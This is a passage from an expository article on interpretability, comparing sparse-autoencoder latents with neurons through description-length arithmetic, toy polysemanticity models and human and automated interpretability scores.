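The paper's other comparison is a dictionary with one direction for every possible text of 128 tokens. Naming one of these texts takes about 1,999 bits, so the formula gives 2,006. (The paper states 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999 instead of 7 plus 1,999.) This is still more than the SAE's 1,405 bits, even though L0 is only 1. The corrected figure makes this code shorter than the raw activations, but it leaves out the size of the dictionary, which would be astronomically large.

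Lower L0 can also reflect a less useful choice of latents. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Two latents, one for each feature, have a mean L0 of 0.2. Adding a third latent for "A and B together", and keeping the other two off when it is on, lowers the mean L0 to 0.19 with the same reconstruction. But if each latent is encoded separately, the average description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 9% of inputs, the third latent reduces the description length from 0.938 to 0.598 bits. Mean L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the combined latent is useful or redundant.

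Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with different widths but equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The widest had the lowest L0, and their latents resembled whole digits from the data set. The narrowest had latents for small fragments. SAEs of intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

Reconstruction error has to be part of the comparison too. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error of SAEs on GPT-4 activations from the number of latents and the number active. An error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the mean activation vector. The formula gives the errors below, next to the bits needed to name the active set:

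| Latents | Active | Predicted error | Bits to name the active set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.42 | 426 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.34 | 1,460 |
| 16,777,216 | 32 | 0.30 | 650 |

The first and third SAEs have the same L0 but quite different errors. Widening the dictionary reduces the error more than activating four times as many latents, and adds far fewer bits per token, but it requires storing 128 times as many directions. Gao and colleagues similarly warn against comparing errors across widths, because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve.

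An error that looks moderate can also make the language model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) combines these quantities into one total by adding the bits for the code, for the remaining error at a fixed tolerance and for the dictionary, whose bits are spread over all the tokens it encodes. The paper uses this total to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are small subspaces instead of single directions. On activations from the image model DINOv3, the subspace dictionaries needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested, and subspaces of two to four dimensions did best. Each active subspace adds several coefficients to the code, so counting only active units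 would have understated the bits these dictionaries needed.

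## How neuron sparsity and dictionary sparsity come apart

For the same activation vector, the number of active neurons can be higher or lower than the number of active dictionary directions. Take a layer of four ReLU neurons and a dictionary of five directions. One is the fourth neuron axis, e₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1), and the others are the Hadamard rows:

r₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), r₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), r₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), r₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

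The table gives the sparsest exact code for four activation vectors, one for each combination of sparse and dense.

| Activation vector | Sparsest code | Active neurons | Active directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 2) | 2e₄ | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2r₁ | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2e₄ + 2r₂ + 2r₃ | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| (4, 1, 2, 1) | 4r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃ + r₄ | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

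Researchers fit SAEs in the hope that most activation vectors are like (1, 1, 1, 1), with many active neurons but a short code. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) has only one active neuron, but the dictionary has no direction along that neuron's axis, so its code needs three directions whose other entries cancel out. For (4, 1, 2, 1), neither the neuron description nor the dictionary code is short.

### A limit on the number of active neurons

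The two counts are linked through the L0 of the dictionary directions themselves. Suppose that h is exactly a weighted sum of some active directions, and leave out the constant vector b for now. If every active direction has a zero in position i, then h also has a zero there. A neuron can therefore be active only if at least one active direction has a nonzero entry for it, which gives

L0(h) ≤ the sum of L0(d) over the active directions d

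The two sides are equal for (1, 1, 1, 1), where one direction with four nonzero entries activates four neurons. For (2, 0, 0, 0), the limit is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, but only one neuron is active because the directions overlap and cancel. If b is nonzero, the right-hand side must also include its L0.

The same inequality gives a minimum number of active directions. If no direction involves more than 27 neurons, a vector with 83 active neurons needs at least four directions, because three can cover at most 81.

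Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script from their SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a layer of 512 neurons. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. The latent's direction has 27 entries with an absolute value of at least 0.1. If four latents like this are active and each uses a different set of 27 neurons, with no overlap, up to 108 of the 512 neurons are active (21%), compared with 4 of the 4,096 latents (0.1%).

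With 32 active latents, the limit rises to 864 neurons, more than the layer has. If each latent used 27 randomly chosen neurons and no contributions cancelled, about 422 of the 512 neurons would be active on average, even though less than 1% of the latents would be active.

These figures probably understate the difference, because 27 is the number of entries above a cutoff, not the number of nonzero entries (L0). The direction has length 1, and 27 entries of 0.1 would account for only 27% of its squared length. The other 485 entries could supply the rest with values of about 0.04 each. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE latents typically combine "extremely many neurons", each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how the network computes them.

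The three largest entries of the Arabic-script direction by magnitude are negative. ReLU neurons can't have negative activations, so in an accurate reconstruction these entries must offset positive amounts from b or other latents. An active latent can therefore turn neurons off as well as on in the reconstruction.

### Why the best dictionary is never denser

If a dictionary contains all the neuron axes, a vector with k active neurons has an exact code with k active directions, which are the axes of those neurons. The sparsest exact code therefore has at most k active directions, and it may have fewer if the dictionary also contains other directions. In the table above, adding the other three neuron axes would reduce the code for (2, 0, 0, 0) from three directions to one.

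A dictionary with 4,096 directions could include all 512 neuron axes using only an eighth of its directions. (A gated block would need 1,024, because its activations can be negative while SAE coefficients usually can't, so each axis has to appear with both signs.) The neuron axes are fixed, so r₁ can't be added to them. Since a wide enough dictionary can always at least match the neurons, a lower L0 for the best dictionary is weak evidence against them.

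A trained SAE can still have more active latents than there are active neurons. Experimenters may choose a k above the number of active neurons. For example, a TopK SAE with k = 128 normally uses 128 latents even on a token with 83 active neurons. The encoder may also fail to compute the sparsest code, as the amortisation gap shows.

An L1 penalty can also be lower for a denser code than for a sparser one. For example, coding h = (3, 4, 0, 0) with two neuron axes gives an L1 penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A dictionary could also contain three directions of length 1, each the sum of 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and a small part in the last two coordinates. If the small parts point 120 degrees apart, they cancel when the three directions are added with equal coefficients. This code reproduces h exactly with a lower penalty of about 5.56, although it has three active latents instead of two.

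A language model with a known sparse code provides a more realistic test. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule keeps at most eight active on each token, so every MLP output is a weighted sum of at most eight known vectors, the columns of the down-projection. They then trained an SAE on the outputs of one layer, with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, so it had enough latents to represent every column.

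The SAE had a reconstruction error of 3.8%, while the neurons' own code has none. The cosine similarity between each true vector and the most similar SAE direction averaged only 0.465. A transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but predicts the MLP output from the MLP input, had an error of 1% and an average cosine similarity of 0.709. The transcoder also did better than the SAE with 4 or 16 active latents and with BatchTopK.

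The SAE's decoder could have represented the true vectors exactly, but its encoder had to infer the eight active neurons from an output with only 256 coordinates, which a single matrix and bias may not be able to do. This step is easier for the transcoder because it receives the same input as the neurons. The experiment shows that a trained SAE can miss a sparse code that exists, but it doesn't show which of these limits mattered most.

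### Three ways for features to miss the neurons

The counts differ for several reasons, and a dictionary doesn't help equally with all of them.

**Rotation.** The features may not align with the neuron axes even when there are enough neurons for all of them. If four features lie along r₁ to r₄, each one activates all four neurons. A dictionary of four directions can separate them, so an ordinary change of basis is enough.

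In **superposition**, there are more features than neurons, so a change of basis can't separate them all. An overcomplete dictionary still can if few features are active at once, as with the eight directions in four dimensions from the previous section.

A neuron may merge several features by responding to them in the same way. If features A and B both produce h = (1, 0, 0, 0), then one neuron and one dictionary direction are active in each case. Both counts are as low as possible, but the neuron is polysemantic. An SAE can't separate A from B either, because it computes its code from h alone and h is the same for both.

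No single neuron clearly corresponds to the SAE's Arabic-script latent. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 texts that activated them most, and found only one, with a single Arabic-script text. When they compared the latent with every neuron over about 40 million tokens, the most correlated neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. A second transformer, trained from a different random seed, had a latent whose activity correlated with the original's at 0.91, so the latent is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

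Bricken and colleagues see superposition as the natural explanation for the mixed neuron, because a text is rarely in two languages at once, so features for different languages can share a neuron with little interference. But a rotation could also spread one feature over 27 neurons. The dictionary's 4,096 latents aren't enough to establish superposition, since SAEs can use extra latents for combinations of features. Establishing it would require showing that the layer represents more than 512 distinguishable features.

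To study a case in which the units are known, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of their sparse layer, which has 8,192. They then measured the average activity of the dense neurons when each sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one dense neuron. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

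These numbers fit the limit derived above. If eight sparse neurons are active and each corresponds to 20 dense neurons, up to 160 of the 1,024 dense neurons are active, or 16%, compared with 0.1% of the sparse ones. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. This is good evidence that compressing a sparse layer produces polysemantic neurons. But the small network only learned to copy another network's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that language models acquire their polysemantic neurons this way.

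### When only one neuron is active

Training a network's neurons to be as sparse as possible doesn't necessarily make them monosemantic. In experiments by Bricken and colleagues, neurons stayed polysemantic even with one-hot activations, where only one neuron is active at a time. One-hot activations prevent superposition, because two features can't share a pattern of several neurons, so the polysemanticity must come from merging several features into one neuron.

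To see how far their toy explanation from the opening section extends, let there be n equally likely contexts instead of four, and let the single on-off neuron fire for k of them. The model then has to guess among k tokens when the neuron is on and n − k when it is off. Its cross-entropy, the average of −ln of the probability it gives to the correct token, is

(k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k)

For the original four contexts, A to D, the table compares this with the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

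| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the neuron fires for half of the contexts, because its state then carries the most information. Squared error is the same however the neuron divides the contexts into two groups. When g tokens are equally likely, the model's squared error is 1 − 1/g, and the average over all contexts is 1 − k/n, where k is the number of groups. The last three rows each have two groups, so the average is 1 − 2/n in all three.

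So the argument depends on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues drew the same distinction and noted that SAEs are trained with squared error, so their latents don't face the same pressure to merge features. Changing the loss isn't an easy remedy for language models, because they are trained with cross-entropy.

The argument also depends on a shortage of neurons. With one neuron for each context, the model can identify every context and reach a loss of zero without merging any. The result also depends on how often each context occurs. If A occurs 70% of the time and the others 10% each, a neuron that fires only for A gives a loss of 0.33, and one that fires for A and B gives 0.44, so a common feature can get its own neuron. But most features in text, like Arabic script, are rare, and pooling them gives a lower loss when neurons are scarce.

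The restriction to on and off might seem to drive the result, but removing it can make matters worse. Let the neuron take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the contexts A to D. Number the tokens j = 1 to 4 in the same order, and let token j have the score

10(ja − j²/2)

where a is the neuron's activation. The score is a constant plus a multiple of a, so one neuron with fixed output weights can produce it. After the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, the correct token always has the highest probability and the loss is about 0.01. The neuron now responds to all four contexts, and only the size of its activation distinguishes them. L0 ignores that size, and a dictionary can't assign the four contexts different directions because they all lie along one axis.

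In a real transformer, other parts of the network also contribute to the prediction. Suppose they already show whether the context is in the pair A and C or the pair B and D. A neuron that fires for A and B then provides the remaining information needed to identify the context, which brings the loss to zero. A neuron that fires only for A leaves B and D indistinguishable, so the loss is 0.35. Polysemantic neurons can therefore have an advantage even when the model has enough information to identify the context exactly.

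The toy model explains why sparse neurons can remain polysemantic, but not how often they will. The neurons in *Sparse Transformer* suggest that polysemanticity can be much milder when the layer is wide. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use only that description to sort 20 new texts into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test.

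| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | At most 8 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, same prediction loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |

The comparison at equal width shows that sparsity had an effect separate from the number of neurons. All three models were trained with cross-entropy, so training with this loss can still produce fairly clear neurons. The result is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' result, because 8,192 neurons cover many of the contexts in simple children's stories, and a combination of eight active neurons can identify far more contexts than a single active neuron can. The test sampled active texts in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so it provides less evidence about weak activations.

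The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues estimated from 35 models of different widths and sparsities that a layer with 8 active neurons must be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. They tested this only on small models and simple text.

### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Features can merge onto one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own and merging has no benefit. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) demonstrates this in a small autoencoder with n features, m ≥ n neurons, and an L1 penalty on the activations. Each input contains exactly one feature.

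1. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons.
2. Training for accurate output increases each weight in proportion to its current size, while the L1 penalty reduces all weights by the same amount. Large weights grow and small ones shrink until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one with the largest initial weight.
3. Two given features have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/2m pairs should collide.
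4. In half of the collisions the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. In the other half, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output can tell these apart, so training has no reason to separate them.

This predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons and 4 when there are 4,096. In experiments across this range, the number of polysemantic neurons closely followed the formula. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to eliminate polysemanticity, since the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one only with more than 16,384 neurons.

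A dictionary can separate features A and B, unlike the features that merge in the one-hot toy model. If A produces (1, 0, 0, 0) and B produces (−1, 0, 0, 0), an SAE can use one latent for each direction. When either feature appears alone, one neuron and one latent are active, but only the neuron is polysemantic.

The result depends on the assumption that features never occur together. If A and B were both present, their contributions would cancel and the neuron would output zero. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity*, the blog version of the paper, predicted that far fewer neurons would be polysemantic if features co-occurred. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The hidden neurons in their model can also have negative activations, unlike ReLU neurons.

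Shi and colleagues conclude that the source of polysemantic responses can't be determined from the responses alone. The source matters in practice because accidental sharing depends on the starting weights, and removing it may not require a wider network. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature.

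### Training networks for clearer neurons

Researchers have tried several ways of changing a network so that its neurons become easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, which multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding entry of softmax(x), a set of positive numbers that add up to 1. Large entries then suppress small ones:

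- SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)
- SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)
- SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

SoLU weakens features that are spread over many neurons but preserves the size of a feature that lies along one neuron axis. To test whether this made neurons easier to interpret, researchers spent a minute or two per neuron reading the texts that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. They found a plausible single meaning for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gap was smaller at 64 layers, the largest size tested, where the figures were 42% and 33%.

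SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function removed this performance loss, but it probably also allowed superposition to return. LayerNorm rescales its whole input, so a pattern that SoLU has shrunk can return to its former size. LayerNorm also cancels the softmax denominator, which is the same for every neuron. After the LayerNorm, there were many more weak activations that didn't fit a neuron's apparent meaning.

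They later became more pessimistic about their measure as well. Texts that strongly activate a neuron show only what it responds to when strongly active, and a network can represent other features with weak activations. *TopK Language Models* (2025) avoided small leftover activations in selected layers by setting all but the k largest to zero. It found that gradually increasing the sparsity during training improved the models.

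Mixtures of experts are sparse to save computation, but their neurons may also be easier to interpret. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found this in toy autoencoders with synthetic data. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 language models by training classifiers to detect 58 properties of text from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. In mixtures of experts, a classifier using the best single neuron often did nearly as well as one using a larger group, while in ordinary models it did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token.

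This comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. The classifiers received only tokens that the router had sent to the expert in question, so the tokens were already partly sorted. The comparison also used the best expert for each property, which gave mixtures more chances to contain a suitable neuron. Even a neuron that classifies one property well could respond to others that the test didn't include, so a good single-neuron classifier doesn't show that its neuron represents only one property.

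In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with sparse weights instead of relying mainly on sparse activations. In their sparsest models, trained on Python code, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing 1 in 4 to be nonzero. The circuits needed to reproduce simple behaviours in these models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

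Many neurons in these circuits had simple meanings. In a circuit that closes quotation marks, for example, one neuron detected an opening quote and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Only some of that circuit's units kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over units that also had other functions.

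Some activation sparsity made the models easier to understand, but too much worsened the trade-off between prediction loss and circuit size. With sparser weights, Gao and colleagues could leave more neurons active without making them polysemantic. These models required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which rules out the method for the largest models. The researchers therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations. In two early tests, changing one unit in the sparse model and mapping the change to the ordinary model shifted its prediction in the expected direction.

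## Which units are easier to describe

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found neurons with simple meanings in models they had trained to have them. Most language models aren't trained this way, so researchers trying to understand one have to choose between its existing neurons and a dictionary's latents. They might prefer latents if those are easier to describe. A unit is easy to describe if a person or a language model can write a description of what activates it that correctly predicts its activity on new inputs.

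### How a description gets a score

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a test in which one language model describes a unit and another uses the description to predict the unit's activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model, as follows:

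1. They ran the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and rescaled the unit's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. GPT-4 read five of the 20 fragments that activated the unit most and wrote a description.
3. GPT-3.5 received the description and ten other fragments, five that activated the unit strongly and five chosen at random. It guessed the unit's activation on every token.
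4. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.

The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The third latent's description, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", is easy to apply. The second latent's description, "actions performed by a subject or object", did not help predict its activations. A low score can result from the unit, the description or the model that predicts activations from the description. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote descriptions that scored higher, but GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than people's.

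The score also depends on the choice of test fragments. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on Korean text, 4 on HTTP requests and 2 on academic citations, and these make up 1%, 5% and 10% of tokens. The description "Korean text" covers only a sixteenth of the tokens on which the neuron is active, and a fifth of its total activation. But the fragments that activate the neuron most are all Korean, so the description looks perfect if only those are tested. Tests that use only the strongest examples therefore give polysemantic units scores that are too high.

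For rarely active units, even a low rate of false positives can make the correlation between predicted and actual activity low. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and its description identifies every active token but also wrongly predicts activity on 1% of the inactive ones. If the unit is active on 46% of the test tokens, the correlation is 0.99. If it is active on 0.01% of them, the correlation is only 0.10, because nearly all the predicted activity is false. Adding active examples until they make up half of the test raises the correlation to 0.99, but it also makes the test much easier, since the description only has to distinguish strong activity from none. An imprecise description is enough if the active examples are in Arabic script and the rest are in English.

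### Neurons and latents in small language models

Bricken and colleagues designed their comparison to avoid the problem with top examples. They divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals, sampled text from all of them and scored the intervals separately. The units came from their one-layer model with 512 ReLU neurons and its dictionary of 4,096 latents. A rater formed a hypothesis about each unit and then awarded points for:

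- confidence in the hypothesis (up to 3)
- how well the most active tokens fit it (up to 5)
- how well the output tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it (up to 3)
- how specific the hypothesis is (up to 3)

A rater scored 412 intervals from 162 units for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis, and the researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents.

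The difference is very large, but a single rater gave all the scores, and he was an author who had helped write the rubric. He did not know which units were neurons, although a unit that responds only to Arabic script is probably easy to recognise as a latent. The researchers also left out 460 latents that were dead or active on less than one token in a million. These were 11% of the dictionary, so including them would probably not have changed the median much.

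Bricken and colleagues also ran two automatic tests with the language model Claude. In the first, Claude described each unit and predicted its activations on 60 short examples, half of them drawn from across the activation range. Latents scored higher than neurons, but they are also active less often, which complicates the comparison. On random text, the average latent was inactive on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%. When the researchers weighted the examples to match their natural frequency, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. As calculated above, this can happen even when the descriptions are good.

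In the second test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge which output tokens a unit makes more likely. The test used 50 tokens that each unit strongly promotes and 50 random ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy no matter how rarely the unit was active. Average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons. This is better evidence than the first test, in which latents fitted to a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than latents fitted to the original model.

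These neurons may not be typical. They were active on 46% of tokens in random text, while the ReLU neurons in T5-Base were active on 2.7% on average. Neurons in a larger, sparser model could be easier to describe. Neel Nanda replicated part of the study on a one-layer model with GELU, a smooth activation function, and found that many of its latents were interpretable too.

Cunningham and colleagues compared dictionary latents with the original coordinates, random directions, principal components (PCA) and independent components (ICA), using 150 units from each set. Most of their tests used the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates, and their main dictionary had 1,024 latents. The latents scored much higher than all the alternatives in the early layers, but were comparable to ICA by layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer. All the methods scored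 lower when the test used only random fragments, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in early layers.

The original coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions. This is expected of axes that the architecture doesn't privilege, so it is not evidence against neurons. For MLP activations, where the comparison does concern neurons, Cunningham and colleagues reported that many latents scored higher than the neurons, but many others were dead. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score.

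Dictionaries with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions also produced latents with high scores. Latents can therefore have better descriptions than coordinates even when the dictionary is not overcomplete. However, the smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which is a reason to prefer wide ones. The score doesn't measure reconstruction accuracy.

Descriptions of latents also leave out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The MLP in Bricken and colleagues' model reduces prediction loss, and replacing its activations with their reconstructions removed 21% of that reduction. In Pythia-70M, replacing the residual stream at layer 2 with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. The complete set of neurons has no reconstruction error, even if individual neurons are harder to describe.

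### Descriptions of every neuron in a model

OpenAI has since published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much larger model. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, description scores fall sharply as the model under study gets larger. Results from a one-layer model therefore may not extend to a large one, though this trend gives no reason to expect neurons in large models to be easier to describe. The activation function also affects the scores, since OpenAI could raise them by training the model under study with a different one.

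Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions, which made the process cheap. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automatic measures. Llama has gated MLP blocks, so these are the kind of neuron found in most recent language models.

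The result shows that describing neurons at this scale is practical, but a description that matches an expert's can still be poor, because the expert may also fail to find a good description for a neuron that responds to several unrelated properties. The result also doesn't show that neurons are as easy to describe as latents, which would require scoring both with the same method.

Polysemantic neurons may be hard to describe partly because each is given a single description. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that existing methods produce vague generalisations when they force one description onto such a neuron. If a neuron responds to both Korean and HTTP requests, "text that isn't ordinary English prose" would cover both, but also much else. Separate descriptions could be more accurate, though the neuron's activity alone would still not show which one applies.

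Latents have a practical disadvantage because there are so many of them. Describing all the latents in one public collection of SAEs for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 would take tens of millions of descriptions, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

### Matching images to a unit

In a larger study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) recruited 481 participants for three experiments comparing the two kinds of unit in the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. They analysed answers from 392 of them, after excluding people who failed attention checks or other criteria.

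On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine that didn't, and two new images between the two sets. They had to choose the new image that belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The choice should be easy if the activating images share a clear pattern, and participants didn't have to describe that pattern in words. Each participant saw images for only neurons or only dictionary directions.

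The researchers chose 80 neurons in each network and matched each with a dictionary direction:

1. They collected the 300 images that activated the neuron most.
2. They approximated the whole layer's activations on those images as sums of ten directions, with no negative entries or coefficients. This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation.
3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

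In the first experiment, participants could choose the correct image without noticing the pattern that activates the unit. For example, if the activating images all showed monkeys and the others showed vehicles, they could just choose the monkey. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related categories as far as possible.

| Network | Control for image category | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
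|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the second experiment, if we assume participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it on about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with dictionary directions. The dictionary's advantage is clear, but far smaller than in the language model, where the medians were 0 and 12. Many of the neurons also had a recognisable pattern.

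Colin and colleagues showed only images that activated a unit strongly, drawn at random from the top 150, so their results don't show whether either kind of unit keeps its meaning at lower activations. They also checked that the dictionary directions mattered to the networks' outputs. In ResNet50 the directions had about as much influence as the matching neurons, and in VGG16 they had slightly more.

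ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when participants saw dictionary directions, but there was no significant difference when they saw neurons. ResNet50's directions were also spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater superposition. But a rotation of the neuron basis could also spread them, and this dictionary has only ten directions, fewer than the layer has neurons. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that even principal components were more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. These results and those from the small Pythia dictionaries suggest that some of the advantage of learned directions comes from better axes, which don't require more directions than dimensions.

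### Telling known concepts apart

Another approach starts with labelled concepts and measures how differently a unit responds to each. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this for Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each of k concepts, they estimated the distribution of the unit's activations on inputs with that concept. They then computed

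D = √((H(M) − mean of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k)

where fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of these distributions and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose a unit is strongly active on 75% of inputs with concept A and 25% of inputs with concept B, and weakly active on the rest. M is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the distribution for each concept has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. D is the square root of the difference, or about 0.43. The table gives the average over all units, with the number of concepts in brackets after each data set.

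| Units | Parts of speech (4) | News topics (4) | Emotions (6) | Encyclopedia topics (14) | Named entities (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma coordinates | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, about 16,000 latents, L0 of 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma, about 16,000 latents, L0 of 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma, about 65,000 latents, L0 of 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
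| DeepSeek coordinates | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek latents | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Latents separate the concepts better than neurons do in every case, and sparser codes do so better than denser ones of the same width. But a unit gets a D of 1 whenever all its activations come from inputs with one concept, so a latent that is active on only one input always gets a D of 1. Some of the increase in D with sparsity could therefore come simply from latents being active on fewer inputs.

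A high D also doesn't guarantee that a unit is monosemantic in the usual sense. The neuron from the previous section that takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for contexts A to D would score 1, even though it responds to all four. The score measures whether one can recognise a concept from the unit's activation, which is useful but doesn't show that the unit has only one meaning.

Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for any component of a hidden state, so the coordinates in the table belong to the residual stream. The results are good evidence that latents separate these concepts better than arbitrary axes do, but the experiments didn't include MLP neurons.

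They also tried to remove one concept from a model's predictions while preserving the others, by weakening each activation according to how typical it is of the target concept. They excluded latents that were active on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs, so very rare latents could not produce the result. For news topics in Gemma, weakening coordinates reduced accuracy on the target topic by 34.7 percentage points more than the average reduction on other topics. With latents of the widest, sparsest SAE, this difference was 60.1 points. Perplexity rose by 0.230 with the latents and by 0.394 with the coordinates.

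This advantage depended on the method and the model. When the researchers set the most relevant units to zero, latents did better than coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons. In DeepSeek, the partial method again removed news topics more selectively when applied to latents than to coordinates, but it also raised perplexity more, by 4.244 compared with 0.182.

### Detecting a property from a few latents

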